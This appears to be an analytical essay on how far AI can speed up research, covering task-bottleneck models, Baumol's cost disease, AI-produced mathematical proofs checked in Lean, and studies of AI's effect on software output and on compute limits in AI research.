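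These figures depend heavily on how good the machines become and at which tasks. The table uses the same values of theta and s, and assumes that machines do half of all research tasks at the start. The middle column combines the model's formulas, assuming ordinary equipment doesn't improve.

| Human tasks that AI takes over | Speed-up if machines are no better than today | Limit if half the existing machine tasks don't improve | Limit if all machine tasks improve |
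|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1.44 | 2.25 |
| 25% | 1.19 | 2.25 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.44 | 4 | 9 |
| 75% | 1.78 | 9 | 36 |
| 90% | 2.04 | 18 | 225 |

Automating 90 per cent of the human tasks with today's machine productivity only doubles the rate of progress. Making today's machines infinitely productive, without automating more tasks, does little more. Doing both multiplies the rate by 225, because few human tasks remain and everything else takes almost no time. If machines became only ten times as productive, automating the same 90 per cent would multiply the rate by 14.

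Jones chose a tenfold gain as his test for transformative AI because growth became roughly 10 to 20 times faster in the Industrial Revolution. With theta at −1, progress is proportional to one over the square of the drag from the remaining tasks, so a tenfold gain requires cutting that drag to about 32 per cent of its original level. Perfect machines reduce it only to 67 per cent, because human tasks account for that much of it. To reach 32 per cent, AI must also take over slightly more than half of those human tasks, however intelligent it is.

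Above the threshold, the machines don't have to be nearly as good. Jones calculates that a tenfold gain requires machines about 100 times as productive as today's if AI takes over 60 per cent of human tasks, but only about ten times as productive if it takes over 80 per cent. He concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does a few of them.

The threshold of one-half is optimistic for fields that use a lot of equipment, because it holds only if every telescope and building also becomes infinitely productive. If half of the existing machine tasks stay as they are, AI has to take over about 78 per cent of the human tasks before a tenfold gain is possible.

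Whether Amodei's powerful AI would speed up a field tenfold therefore depends on how much of the field's work people can do from a computer. Jones expects this to be nearly all of the work in pure mathematics and software design, and a much smaller share in drug development and particle physics. These are judgements, since he has not measured the tasks in any of those fields.

All these speed-ups are initial effects. Progress may later become harder as researchers use up the easier ideas, or easier as discoveries open new possibilities. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that economic growth and improvements in computer chips both become harder to sustain as they advance. Jones points out that, if this is right, a sudden improvement in AI would raise growth in those areas more at first than later.

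### How strong are the bottlenecks?

The results are very sensitive to theta. For a tenfold gain with perfect machines, AI would have to take over about 30 per cent of human tasks if theta were −0.5, about 53 per cent if it were −1, and 85 per cent as it approaches minus infinity. Economists who disagree about the effects of AI on research may simply be assuming different values of theta.

The main evidence for −1 comes from a 2019 study by Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones, which estimated theta separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were negative in every field, with a median of about −1. A negative theta means weak contributors hurt a project more than strong ones help it.

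But the study compared projects with different people, not different machines. Jones acknowledges this and says the same principles apply. They may, but a weak colleague and a slow instrument may not hold a project back equally. Other members of a team can often cover for a colleague, but they can't do the work of an electron microscope. Theta could therefore be lower for equipment than for people. It could also be higher, if scientists can plan around a known delay more easily than around someone's mistakes.

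The limits are also long extrapolations, since they depend on theta staying the same while machine productivity rises a hundredfold, a millionfold or without end. We can't check this by comparing scientists. When one task takes almost no effort, researchers may reorganise their projects to use more of it, which would make the bottleneck weaker than the old data suggested.

Jones offers two rough tests for fields where nobody has made an estimate. One is whether failure in a single critical task ruins the whole result, as it can when engineers design a rocket or a building. If so, theta is zero or lower. Somebody also has to check each part for mistakes, which adds work. If only people can do this, the automation share falls, so an AI that can reliably check its own output is worth more than its speed alone would suggest.

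The other test is whether progress in a field sped up greatly after one of its tasks improved enormously. Computers have made regressions vastly faster without doing the same for economics, and telescopes and spectrometers have surpassed human senses by enormous factors. Jones takes this as a strong sign that theta is low. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because the test works only for tasks that were a substantial part of the research to begin with, and these may not have been. If a task makes up 1 per cent of a research budget and theta is 0, so that improvements have no ceiling, a millionfold improvement in the task would still raise progress by only 15 per cent.

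New tools also create new work for people. Jones, citing a commentary by the economist Bronwyn Hall, reports that computing transformed several important tasks in particle physics, but the share of tasks that people perform stayed high. That high share could keep progress slow even if theta were not especially low.

Researchers could measure theta directly by varying the quality of the work on each task and recording the effect on the final result. Jones suggests doing this with AI benchmarks such as PaperBench, in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Its designers divided the work into 8,316 separately graded tasks, and in 2025 the best system managed 21 per cent of them. Comparing costs on each task would show which ones AI does more cheaply than people, and an experiment could then estimate theta. Economists have separately tried to estimate how well computing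 power can substitute for labour in AI research as a whole.

An ordinary benchmark score can't serve the same purpose. It is usually the percentage of questions an AI gets right, and this arithmetic average treats each question as independent of the others. An AI that completes 90 per cent of the tasks in a research project may produce nothing useful if the other 10 per cent includes the step that all the rest depend on.

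### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967, the economist William Baumol described a similar problem for whole economies, now called Baumol's cost disease. When some industries become more productive much faster than others, wages in those industries rise, and employers in the slower industries have to raise pay too or lose their workers. A string quartet still needs four musicians, who play no more music in an hour than their predecessors did but expect to earn far more. The services of slow industries therefore become expensive compared with everything else, and people spend more of their income on them.

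Suppose an economy has 100 workers, of whom 50 make goods and 50 look after children and the sick. Each worker produces one unit, and people want equal amounts of goods and care. If machines make goods workers ten times as productive, about 9 workers can make all the goods people want, and the other 91 can provide care. The economy then produces about 91 units of each instead of 50, so output is about 1.8 times as high. Even if goods needed no workers, output would only double. After that, it could grow only as fast as care workers became more productive.

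This is the second half of the double bottleneck that Jones describes. The first is the slow tasks within each field of research. Suppose that, even with those slow tasks, research makes the goods industry 100 times as productive and care 1.5 times as productive. Output in the example then rises slightly less than threefold. For output to rise tenfold, care would have to become at least five times as productive, no matter how productive the goods industry became.

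How much this second bottleneck limits output depends on what people want. In the example, they insist on equal amounts of goods and care. If they accepted a recording in place of a concert, or a monitoring device in place of some visits from a nurse, the fast industry would replace part of the slow one and output could rise further.

### A ceiling on output when physical resources are fixed

In *(Artificial) Intelligence Saturation and the Future of Work*, a Brookings Institution working paper, Kording and Marinescu (2025) apply the idea of a bottleneck to the economy differently, by dividing production into a physical sector and an intelligence sector. The physical sector includes trucks and cooks, as well as surgeons and classroom teachers, whose work takes a lot of thought but must be done in person. The intelligence sector includes everything that people can do remotely. A restaurant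 needs both a cook and a recipe, and better recipes can improve its meals only so much.

Kording and Marinescu calculate total output as a weighted average of the two sectors, the same kind of average Jones uses for research tasks. In their main case, the number corresponding to theta is −0.67. Because it is negative, output levels off if intelligence keeps growing while physical production stays the same. They call this intelligence saturation.

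The two models give different limits even with the same numbers. Suppose theta is −0.67 and intelligence accounts for a third of costs. If physical production can't increase at all, output can rise at most 1.8 times. If managers can use the money they save to buy more of everything else, as a laboratory can in the research model, the limit is about 2.8 times. The Brookings model falls between these limits because workers whose intelligence tasks go to AI can move into physical work and raise its output, but the stock of physical equipment doesn't grow in the main simulations.

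In one simulation, AI takes over every intelligence task within five years and the amount of AI doubles every six months. Wages rise quickly and then level off. In another, AI grows more slowly and the parameter corresponding to theta is positive, meaning intelligence can readily replace physical production. Wages fall while AI is taking over the intelligence tasks, but afterwards they grow without limit. Kording and Marinescu think economists and AI experts are really disagreeing about how easily intelligence and physical production can replace each other. The economists' mild forecasts make sense if the two sectors are complements, and the AI experts' dramatic ones if they are substitutes.

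Nobody has measured that number directly. Kording and Marinescu borrow −0.67 from estimates of how easily American manufacturers can replace labour with capital, reasoning that labour resembles intelligence and capital resembles physical resources. The comparison is loose, since a factory worker supplies both intelligence and physical work. They also chose the weight of the physical sector to illustrate a path in which wages rise and then fall. The model shows that a ceiling exists if the two sectors are complements, but not how high it is.

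They support the idea of saturation with evidence from earlier technology. Computing power grew exponentially for decades, but information and communication technology added at most one percentage point to annual economic growth, even at its peak in the 1990s and 2000s. Early studies of chatbots also found modest gains. Danish workers who used them saved about 3 per cent of their time, and an American survey in late 2024 found savings of 1.4 per cent across all workers.

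This evidence fits saturation, but it also fits other explanations. The chatbot studies cover weak early systems that people were still learning to use. The computers of the 1990s could do only a small part of the thinking in an economy, so their limited effect may have come from a low automation share. Showing saturation would require a case where machines took over most intelligence tasks and output still barely increased.

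The division between the sectors could also change. The average price of an industrial robot fell from more than $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, while the price of using AI for a given task has recently halved about every six months. Kording and Marinescu therefore assume that robots will not replace people in physical work on a large scale. If that assumption is wrong, they suggest relabelling the two sectors as work that machines can do economically and work that they can't. The ceiling would then depend on how much work machines still couldn't do economically, as it does in the model of research.

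## Mathematics: when the whole problem fits inside a computer

The search argument implies that pure mathematics is among the fields with the highest returns to intelligence, and almost no work in it has to wait for a physical process. A candidate proof is text, and finding or checking one takes only thought or calculation. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) points out that a computer can score one candidate and use the result to choose the next, without running an experiment in between.

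In materials science, Google DeepMind's GNoME system proposed 2.2 million new materials and predicted that 380,000 of them would be stable. Laboratories still have to make and test the most promising ones, as Kohli (2026) acknowledges in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, whereas in mathematics another computer program can check the result.

Finding a proof can take a long time even when a computer can check it quickly. As in chess, the possible sequences of steps multiply too quickly to try them all, so the computer still needs a good way to choose which ones to try. Some statements also can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms of mathematics, and no amount of intelligence will change that.

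### How Lean checks a proof

Mathematicians traditionally check a proof by reading it, which can take months. Lean is a programming language that lets a computer do the checking. A mathematician writes the theorem and its proof in Lean, where every term has an exact definition. A small program at Lean's core then confirms that each step follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.

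To prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author writes the two numbers as 2k and 2m, since a number is even if it is twice some whole number. She then has to name a whole number whose double is 2k + 2m, and she offers k + m. Lean confirms this using rules of arithmetic already in its library. If she offers k + 2m by mistake, Lean rejects the proof. She can type "sorry" to leave a gap, but the proof isn't complete until she fills it.

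This gives a search a very reliable test, but a Lean proof can pass it even when the written proof it was meant to translate is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* with a school-level theorem: x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. They gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, a wrong proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 this gives −1, while the original expression gives 1. When they asked the model to put the argument into Lean, it used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted the result, which is a valid proof of the theorem but differs from the written one.

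Someone also has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, since Lean will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. And it can't determine whether a theorem is new or worth proving.

### Proposing and scoring

FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the Google DeepMind systems mentioned earlier, mostly look for mathematical objects and procedures that beat the best ones known. The loop works roughly like this:

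1. A person writes a scoring program, which measures how good a candidate is, and a simple program that produces a first candidate.
2. A language model reads some of the best programs so far and writes a new variation.
3. The computer runs the new program and scores what it produces.
4. Programs with good scores go into the pool that the model draws on in later rounds.

The language model can be wrong most of the time, because the scoring program throws out its failures. FunSearch used this loop on the cap set problem, which is to find the largest number of points, no three on a line, in a many-dimensional grid with three positions in each direction. DeBardeleben reports that FunSearch produced the largest improvement in 20 years to the known lower bound on how fast this number grows with the number of dimensions.

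AlphaEvolve applied a similar loop to a wider range of problems. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices (grids of numbers) takes 64 multiplications by the ordinary method and 49 by a method Volker Strassen published in 1969. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, the first improvement in that setting in 56 years. Anyone can check that the method works by multiplying out the algebra.

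This loop works best when the score shows which of two failed attempts is closer to success. A set of 500 points is better than a set of 490, but a proof with one bad step may be no better than a proof with ten. Proofs are therefore harder to improve gradually than constructions such as point sets.

### Nearly 200 new records in one table

The degree–diameter problem provides some measurements of how quickly such a field can move. Suppose each airport in a network can have direct routes to at most three others, and passengers must be able to travel between any two airports in at most two flights. From one airport you can reach at most three others directly, and at most two new ones from each of those, so the network can have at most 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 airports, and a network of ten does exist.

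For most larger limits, nobody knows the answer, so mathematicians keep a public table of the largest network anyone has found for each of 126 combinations of limits. A computer can check a new entry just by counting the connections and measuring the distances.

DeBardeleben counted 192 record replacements in the table's log for 2026, up to 7 October. They affected 80 of the 126 combinations, so each of those records changed 2.4 times on average. He warns that reporting in earlier years was incomplete and that the count doesn't show that AI caused the increase. People may also have paid the problem more attention in 2026. The count treats a network with one extra point the same as a network twice the size, so it doesn't measure how much the records improved.

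### From test questions to open problems

AI has also improved very quickly on problems that somebody has already solved. Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI. The best score was about 5 per cent when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated. The two scores are not exactly comparable, because Epoch had corrected errors in 42 per cent of FrontierMath's problems and reduced Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. Those errors could have lowered the early scores, but they can't explain a score as low as 5 per cent.

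Open problems are harder to score. In October 2025 a manager at OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, explained that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found existing papers he had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. That was still useful, and the mathematician Terence Tao thought at the time that searching the literature was AI's most immediate benefit to his field.

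The later claims were much stronger. In May 2026 OpenAI published a disproof of an Erdős conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August it published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results on long-standing open problems. OpenAI said each result had cost less than $2,000 in computing, but the software developer Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. This weakens OpenAI's claim that nobody had made progress on the main results for at least a decade, though it doesn't make the proofs wrong.

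OpenAI is not the only company in the race. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have reported advances too.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. For about 90 years, mathematicians have wanted to know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can develop a singularity, where the speed becomes infinite in a finite time. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution.

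OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an unreleased model had proved a singularity can occur. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards and spins faster as its core shrinks, while its total energy stays finite. A smooth external force drives the fluid, which is allowed in the versions of the problem that OpenAI claims to have settled. The result therefore does not by itself show that a fluid without such a force would form a singularity.

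The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI began with about 100 AI agents and increased the number to as many as 10,000. They worked for about 88 hours, exchanged 2.7 million messages and used millions of dollars' worth of computing. Putting the proof into Lean took another 17 hours.

If the proof is right, it is a very clear example of more thinking producing more progress, without a laboratory or new data. But OpenAI had run the model on all six unsolved Millennium problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and in September it announced a solution to only one. A problem may remain unsolved even with this much computing and a reliable way to check answers.

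According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the result. Bastounis and colleagues then compared the Lean code with the written paper and found differences. In one step, the paper controls a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean result needs five and is therefore weaker. In another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different argument. They conclude that the Lean check doesn't establish that the written proof is correct, though they don't claim the proof is wrong.

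Anders Hansen, one of the three, nevertheless thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. At the end of October, the theorem looked sound, but the paper still needed the same scrutiny as any other.

### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. DeBardeleben reports that the company had given an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem in theoretical computer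 science.

Dividing 372 by 4,000 doesn't give a success rate, because one family may hold several results or several proofs of the same result, and OpenAI published only what it judged significant. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, thinks the company should also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Without that list, outsiders can't tell which kinds of problem the model tends to fail on.

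OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two used. OpenAI revised 14 more, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. The withdrawn papers are less than half of 1 per cent of the total, but that figure only reflects errors found on the first day, so the true rate could be much higher.

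About 42 per cent of the main results have a Lean proof. Sutherland expects most of the papers to turn out correct or fixable, but he thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that nobody has put into Lean.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three more results. It published a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about rotating a thin needle, in any number of dimensions. It also published a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a proposed limit on how fast an algorithm can solve certain problems. Most experts had assumed the hypothesis was true. The third result concerns another Millennium problem, whether the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI is withholding that 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, so other people can't read it and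 have little reason to rely on it yet.

### What runs short next

Referees are a likely bottleneck. If an expert needed two weeks to check each of the 372 families, checking them all would take one person about 14 years. Many referees could share the work, but each family needs someone who knows its subject, and those people have other work to do.

Lean can take over some of this work, and writing Lean proofs may itself become a matter of buying more computing. The Navier–Stokes formalisation took 17 hours, about a fifth as long as finding the proof. Matching the code to the written argument is harder. Bastounis and colleagues argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. But their result covers every possible text, so a machine may still translate ordinary papers well, and human referees have to deal with ambiguous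 prose too.

Many of the manuscripts are also difficult to read. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it "straight into the bin". Infobae reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, but that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the papers he looked at were better at citing other people's work.

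The October release gives some reason to doubt that choosing the questions will remain a job for people. Agrawal and colleagues suggested that it would, describing the choice as partly a matter of taste. But several mathematicians suspect that the model posed some of the release's problems itself, because they were so specialised, or so contrary to what experts believed, that nobody at OpenAI would have thought of them. OpenAI did not answer a question from Scientific American about this. Even if the mathematicians are right, coming up with questions that matter is harder than coming up with new ones.

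Mathematicians also depend on one another's unfinished ideas, which they may become less willing to share. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked for nearly a year on problems closely related to Navier–Stokes, partly with OpenAI's tools. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its effort only after receiving information about their work. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the work before it was public, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped to improve its models. Steven Sivek, who belongs to an association of mathematicians that sees AI as a threat, says people now hesitate to discuss work in progress in case someone else solves the problem first (Bañuelos, 2026, *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)*).

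### Are more theorems the same as progress?

Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, thinks the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and he ranks the collection above even the Navier–Stokes result. There is a good case for his enthusiasm, because mathematicians can build on a true theorem without understanding every line of its proof, and a disproof stops people from spending years trying to prove something false. OpenAI says its unit-distance result has already inspired further work in mathematics and computer science.

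After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than twenty winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a declaration against solutions that are cut off from human understanding. More than 8,000 people have since backed it. The signatories fear that mass-producing verdicts of true or false will destroy the conditions in which new ideas develop. Tao compares knowing that a solution exists to hearing a film's ending in advance, because afterwards nobody can explore the problem in quite the same way.

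Yang–Mills theory supports part of their argument. Its predictions already match real-world data, so most physicists assume that it is mathematically sound, and learning only that a machine had proved this would change little for them. A proof would be worth more if it gave people new methods, which they can only get by understanding it. But this is more a reason to want machines to explain their proofs better than to want fewer proofs, and OpenAI has promised clearer explanations in future releases.

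The return to intelligence in mathematics depends on whether the goal is to settle questions or to understand the answers. On 27 September GPT-6 Astra found the first proof of a conjecture that interested Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. He and a colleague spent ten days working out why the proof was right and rewriting it. Then OpenAI published a proof of the same conjecture, and Kogler posted his own paper four hours later. He says his is much better. Those ten days added little more than a second check for anyone who only wanted to know whether the conjecture was true, but they were the slow part of understanding why, and finding the original proof faster would not have shortened them.

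## Software and AI research: fast code, then review, demand and computing power

A computer program, like a proof, is text, and another program can test it within minutes. Jones expects that people could do nearly all the work of designing software from a computer, which in his model allows a very large speed-up. So far, AI has made developers much faster at writing code, but they release only slightly more software. The number of new apps is growing, but their total use has not risen.

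AI research is partly software work, so it shares these limits. It is also limited by computing power, because researchers often can't find out whether an idea for training a model works without training one, which takes chips.

### From an idea to software in use

Suppose a company that makes booking software for dentists wants it to text patients a reminder. The change goes through these steps:

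1. Someone decides that reminders are worth having and describes how they should work.
2. A developer or an AI agent writes the code and saves it in batches called commits.
3. The developer opens a pull request, which asks colleagues to add the change to the main version of the product.
4. Automatic tests run, a reviewer reads the code, and the developer fixes any problems. Someone then merges the change into the product.
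5. The company publishes a release that contains this change and others.
6. Dentists install the release and switch the reminders on, or ignore them.

Tests catch only the mistakes somebody thought to test for. Software that texts reminders to dental patients could pass every test and still send them at three in the morning if nobody wrote a test for the time of day. A good reviewer might notice that problem, but only dentists and patients can show whether the reminders are a good idea.

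### A company that doubled its pull requests

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of using AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

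AI may not have caused all of that rise, so he and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after she started using AI tools, and adjusted for the change in output among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. If she went from 20 pull requests a month to 30 while those coworkers went from 20 to 24, they would credit AI only with the rise from 24 to 30. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

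The true effect could be smaller, because developers chose how much to use the tools, and the most productive ones may have used them more. It could also be larger, because the method leaves out any gain that reached everyone in the same month, such as from the release of a better model.

The developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, and the number of pull requests for new features grew slightly faster than the total. Bug fixes grew fastest, but the records don't show whether developers were fixing old mistakes or new ones that AI had made.

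Reviewers became the bottleneck. The company's pull requests roughly tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The company coped mainly by handing reviews to AI. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 per cent to 68 per cent, while the share reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19 per cent to 84 per cent. The share with comments from human reviewers also fell, from about 39 per cent to 21 per cent.

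It is hard to tell whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 per cent to 85 per cent, which He and colleagues call essentially flat. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but not against a gradual decline. Merge rates can also be high because reviewers are lenient, and badly organised code can work for years before anyone has to change it.

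*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a smaller difference in open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, much as they had in early 2024. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. That gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few very prolific people may account for it.

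The company in the first study was unusually well suited to using AI. It did not limit spending on the tools, and its monthly bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7 times. Much of its code was also new. Adopting AI raised output by about 44 per cent in projects started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from chance. The overall result is closer to an upper bound than to an industry average, according to He and colleagues.

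### Far more code, a few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work into later stages. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code, and compared three kinds of tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write and edit code while the developer watches; and agents that work alone and hand back a finished pull request. The table gives the combined effect of adopting all three.

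| Output per developer | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

The study compared each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because someone in the same year who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately. People also often take up a new tool just as they start a busy period. To see how much this mattered, the study ran the same comparison for Docker, a popular tool without AI. Developers who adopted Docker later made about 23 per cent more commits. Even if that increase was entirely due to timing, it is far below the 109 per cent gain for agents that work alongside a developer.

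The often-quoted 180 per cent rise in commits is the sum of separate estimates of 36, 109 and 34 per cent for the three kinds of tool. The 30 per cent rise in releases combines 10 per cent from autocomplete and 20 per cent from agents that developers supervise. Agents that work alone add nothing to it because they can't publish a release. The release measurement excludes most developers, because they hadn't released anything in the weeks before they adopted the tool.

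The drop from lines to commits is the least informative in the table, because AI tends to write wordy code and a 17-fold increase in lines doesn't mean 17 times as much useful work. The drop from pull requests to projects is ambiguous too, because a developer with spare time may improve her current project instead of joining another.

Releases are closer to what users receive, but a team that publishes monthly will make twelve releases a year however much it puts into each one, so the count probably understates the gain. It may also miss work that takes longer than the 30 weeks the study covers. Still, these effects seem unlikely to hide anything close to a tripling of finished software, and in the other study, work was piling up in at least one place, the review queue.

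### What another line of code is worth

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. How much of a gain at one stage carries through to the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, a team needs the two in fixed proportions, like single-seat planes and pilots. Above one, plenty of either input can make up for a shortage of the other. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25, equivalent to a theta of −3 in Jones's model, which implies a much stronger bottleneck than his usual −1.

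They fitted this number to autocomplete, which helps only with writing code and more than triples the number of lines. If human effort at the later stages stays fixed, the model predicts gains of about 55 per cent in files (the measured gain was 51), 30 per cent in commits (36), 19 per cent in pull requests (11), 13 per cent in projects (14) and 9 per cent in releases (10).

In the same model, an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by about 9.4 per cent, barely more than tripling the supply would. By this estimate, the marginal return to faster code-writing alone has almost run out. The model is simple, with two numbers fitted to five measurements, and it assumes that every stage works the same way. Files, commits and pull requests far exceed its predictions when agents work alongside a developer, as do pull requests when agents work alone. Demirer and colleagues take this as a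 sign that agents also help with later stages, so the bottleneck is moving towards release.

Demirer and colleagues also have some evidence that a smarter model raises output when the developers stay the same. Among the first people to adopt Claude Code, the gain in commits levelled off for several months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. They conclude that the model mattered more than practice with the tool. A separate study by He et al. found that gains grew as developers used AI more, but couldn't separate the effect of practice from that of better models, because developers gained practice over the same months that the models improved.

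### More apps, but no more use

The supply of new apps has clearly increased. Apple's store gained between 30,000 and 50,000 new apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from around 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 by mid-2026, and a long decline in Google's app store ended. Demirer and colleagues added up the ratings or downloads that each month's new apps received in their first three months, and found that the totals were flat or falling in all three stores.

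A larger share of new apps also attracted few users. On Apple's store, the share with fewer than ten ratings in three months rose from about 79 per cent to 86 per cent during 2025. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the extra apps have not noticeably benefited consumers, even by giving them apps that suit them better.

That conclusion goes a little too far. If the number of apps doubles while the share with at least ten ratings falls from 21 to 14 per cent, a third more apps still reach ten ratings. An app that someone writes for her running club could be very useful to its 30 members and still count as a failure. The data also leave out most of the software that companies write for themselves or sell to one another, including the dentists' booking software.

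Even so, the flat totals suggest that a shortage of apps wasn't limiting how much people used them. The new apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them, and the data don't show which. Even an excellent app that an AI writes in an afternoon has to compete for people's limited spare time.

### When testing an idea takes chips

Demand of this kind matters less in AI research, where a laboratory is often the first to use its own discoveries. If a researcher finds a way to train models with half the computing power, her employer can use it in the next model. But she has to try the method to know that it works. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so the most convincing tests use large models and are the most expensive to run.

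AI laboratories need a lot of chips to run experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that only about 10 per cent of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 went on the final training of its models. The rest went on experiments and other training that didn't feed directly into a product. Millions of AIs working as researchers might design better experiments, but they would have to share the same chips to run them.

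Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far researchers and computing power can replace each other. A sceptic would say that researchers can't replace much computing power, because someone eventually has to run the experiment. Others would say that careful thought can reduce the computing power needed, by eliminating bad ideas beforehand or answering a question with a much smaller test.

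Which view is right in the long run depends on the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. If it is below one, adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips soon stops helping. Progress could then accelerate by itself only if each discovery made the next one so much easier that even a fixed team of people would have accelerated, which Whitfill and Wu think unlikely. If the elasticity is above one, AI researchers can work around the shortage of chips, and runaway progress is possible if new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

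### One set of data, two opposite answers

Economists can estimate the elasticity from how firms respond to prices. If computing power becomes half as expensive relative to wages, a laboratory will use twice as much of it per researcher if its elasticity is one, and the same amount if its elasticity is zero.

Whitfill and Wu collected data on wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, although only DeepMind's data go back to 2014. They analysed the data in two ways.

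The first treats computing power as an ordinary input, like electricity. Its price fell sharply relative to wages, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee, which looks like firms switching to the cheaper input. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so halving the relative price would lead a laboratory to use about six times as much computing power per researcher.

The second measure counts experiments close to the size of the best current models. If chips become four times cheaper but the best models need 40 times as much computing power, each of these experiments costs ten times as much. By this measure, the laboratories were spending a growing share of their money on experiments even though the price of experiments was rising faster than wages, which firms do when they can't manage without what they are buying. The estimated elasticity is −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative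 value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

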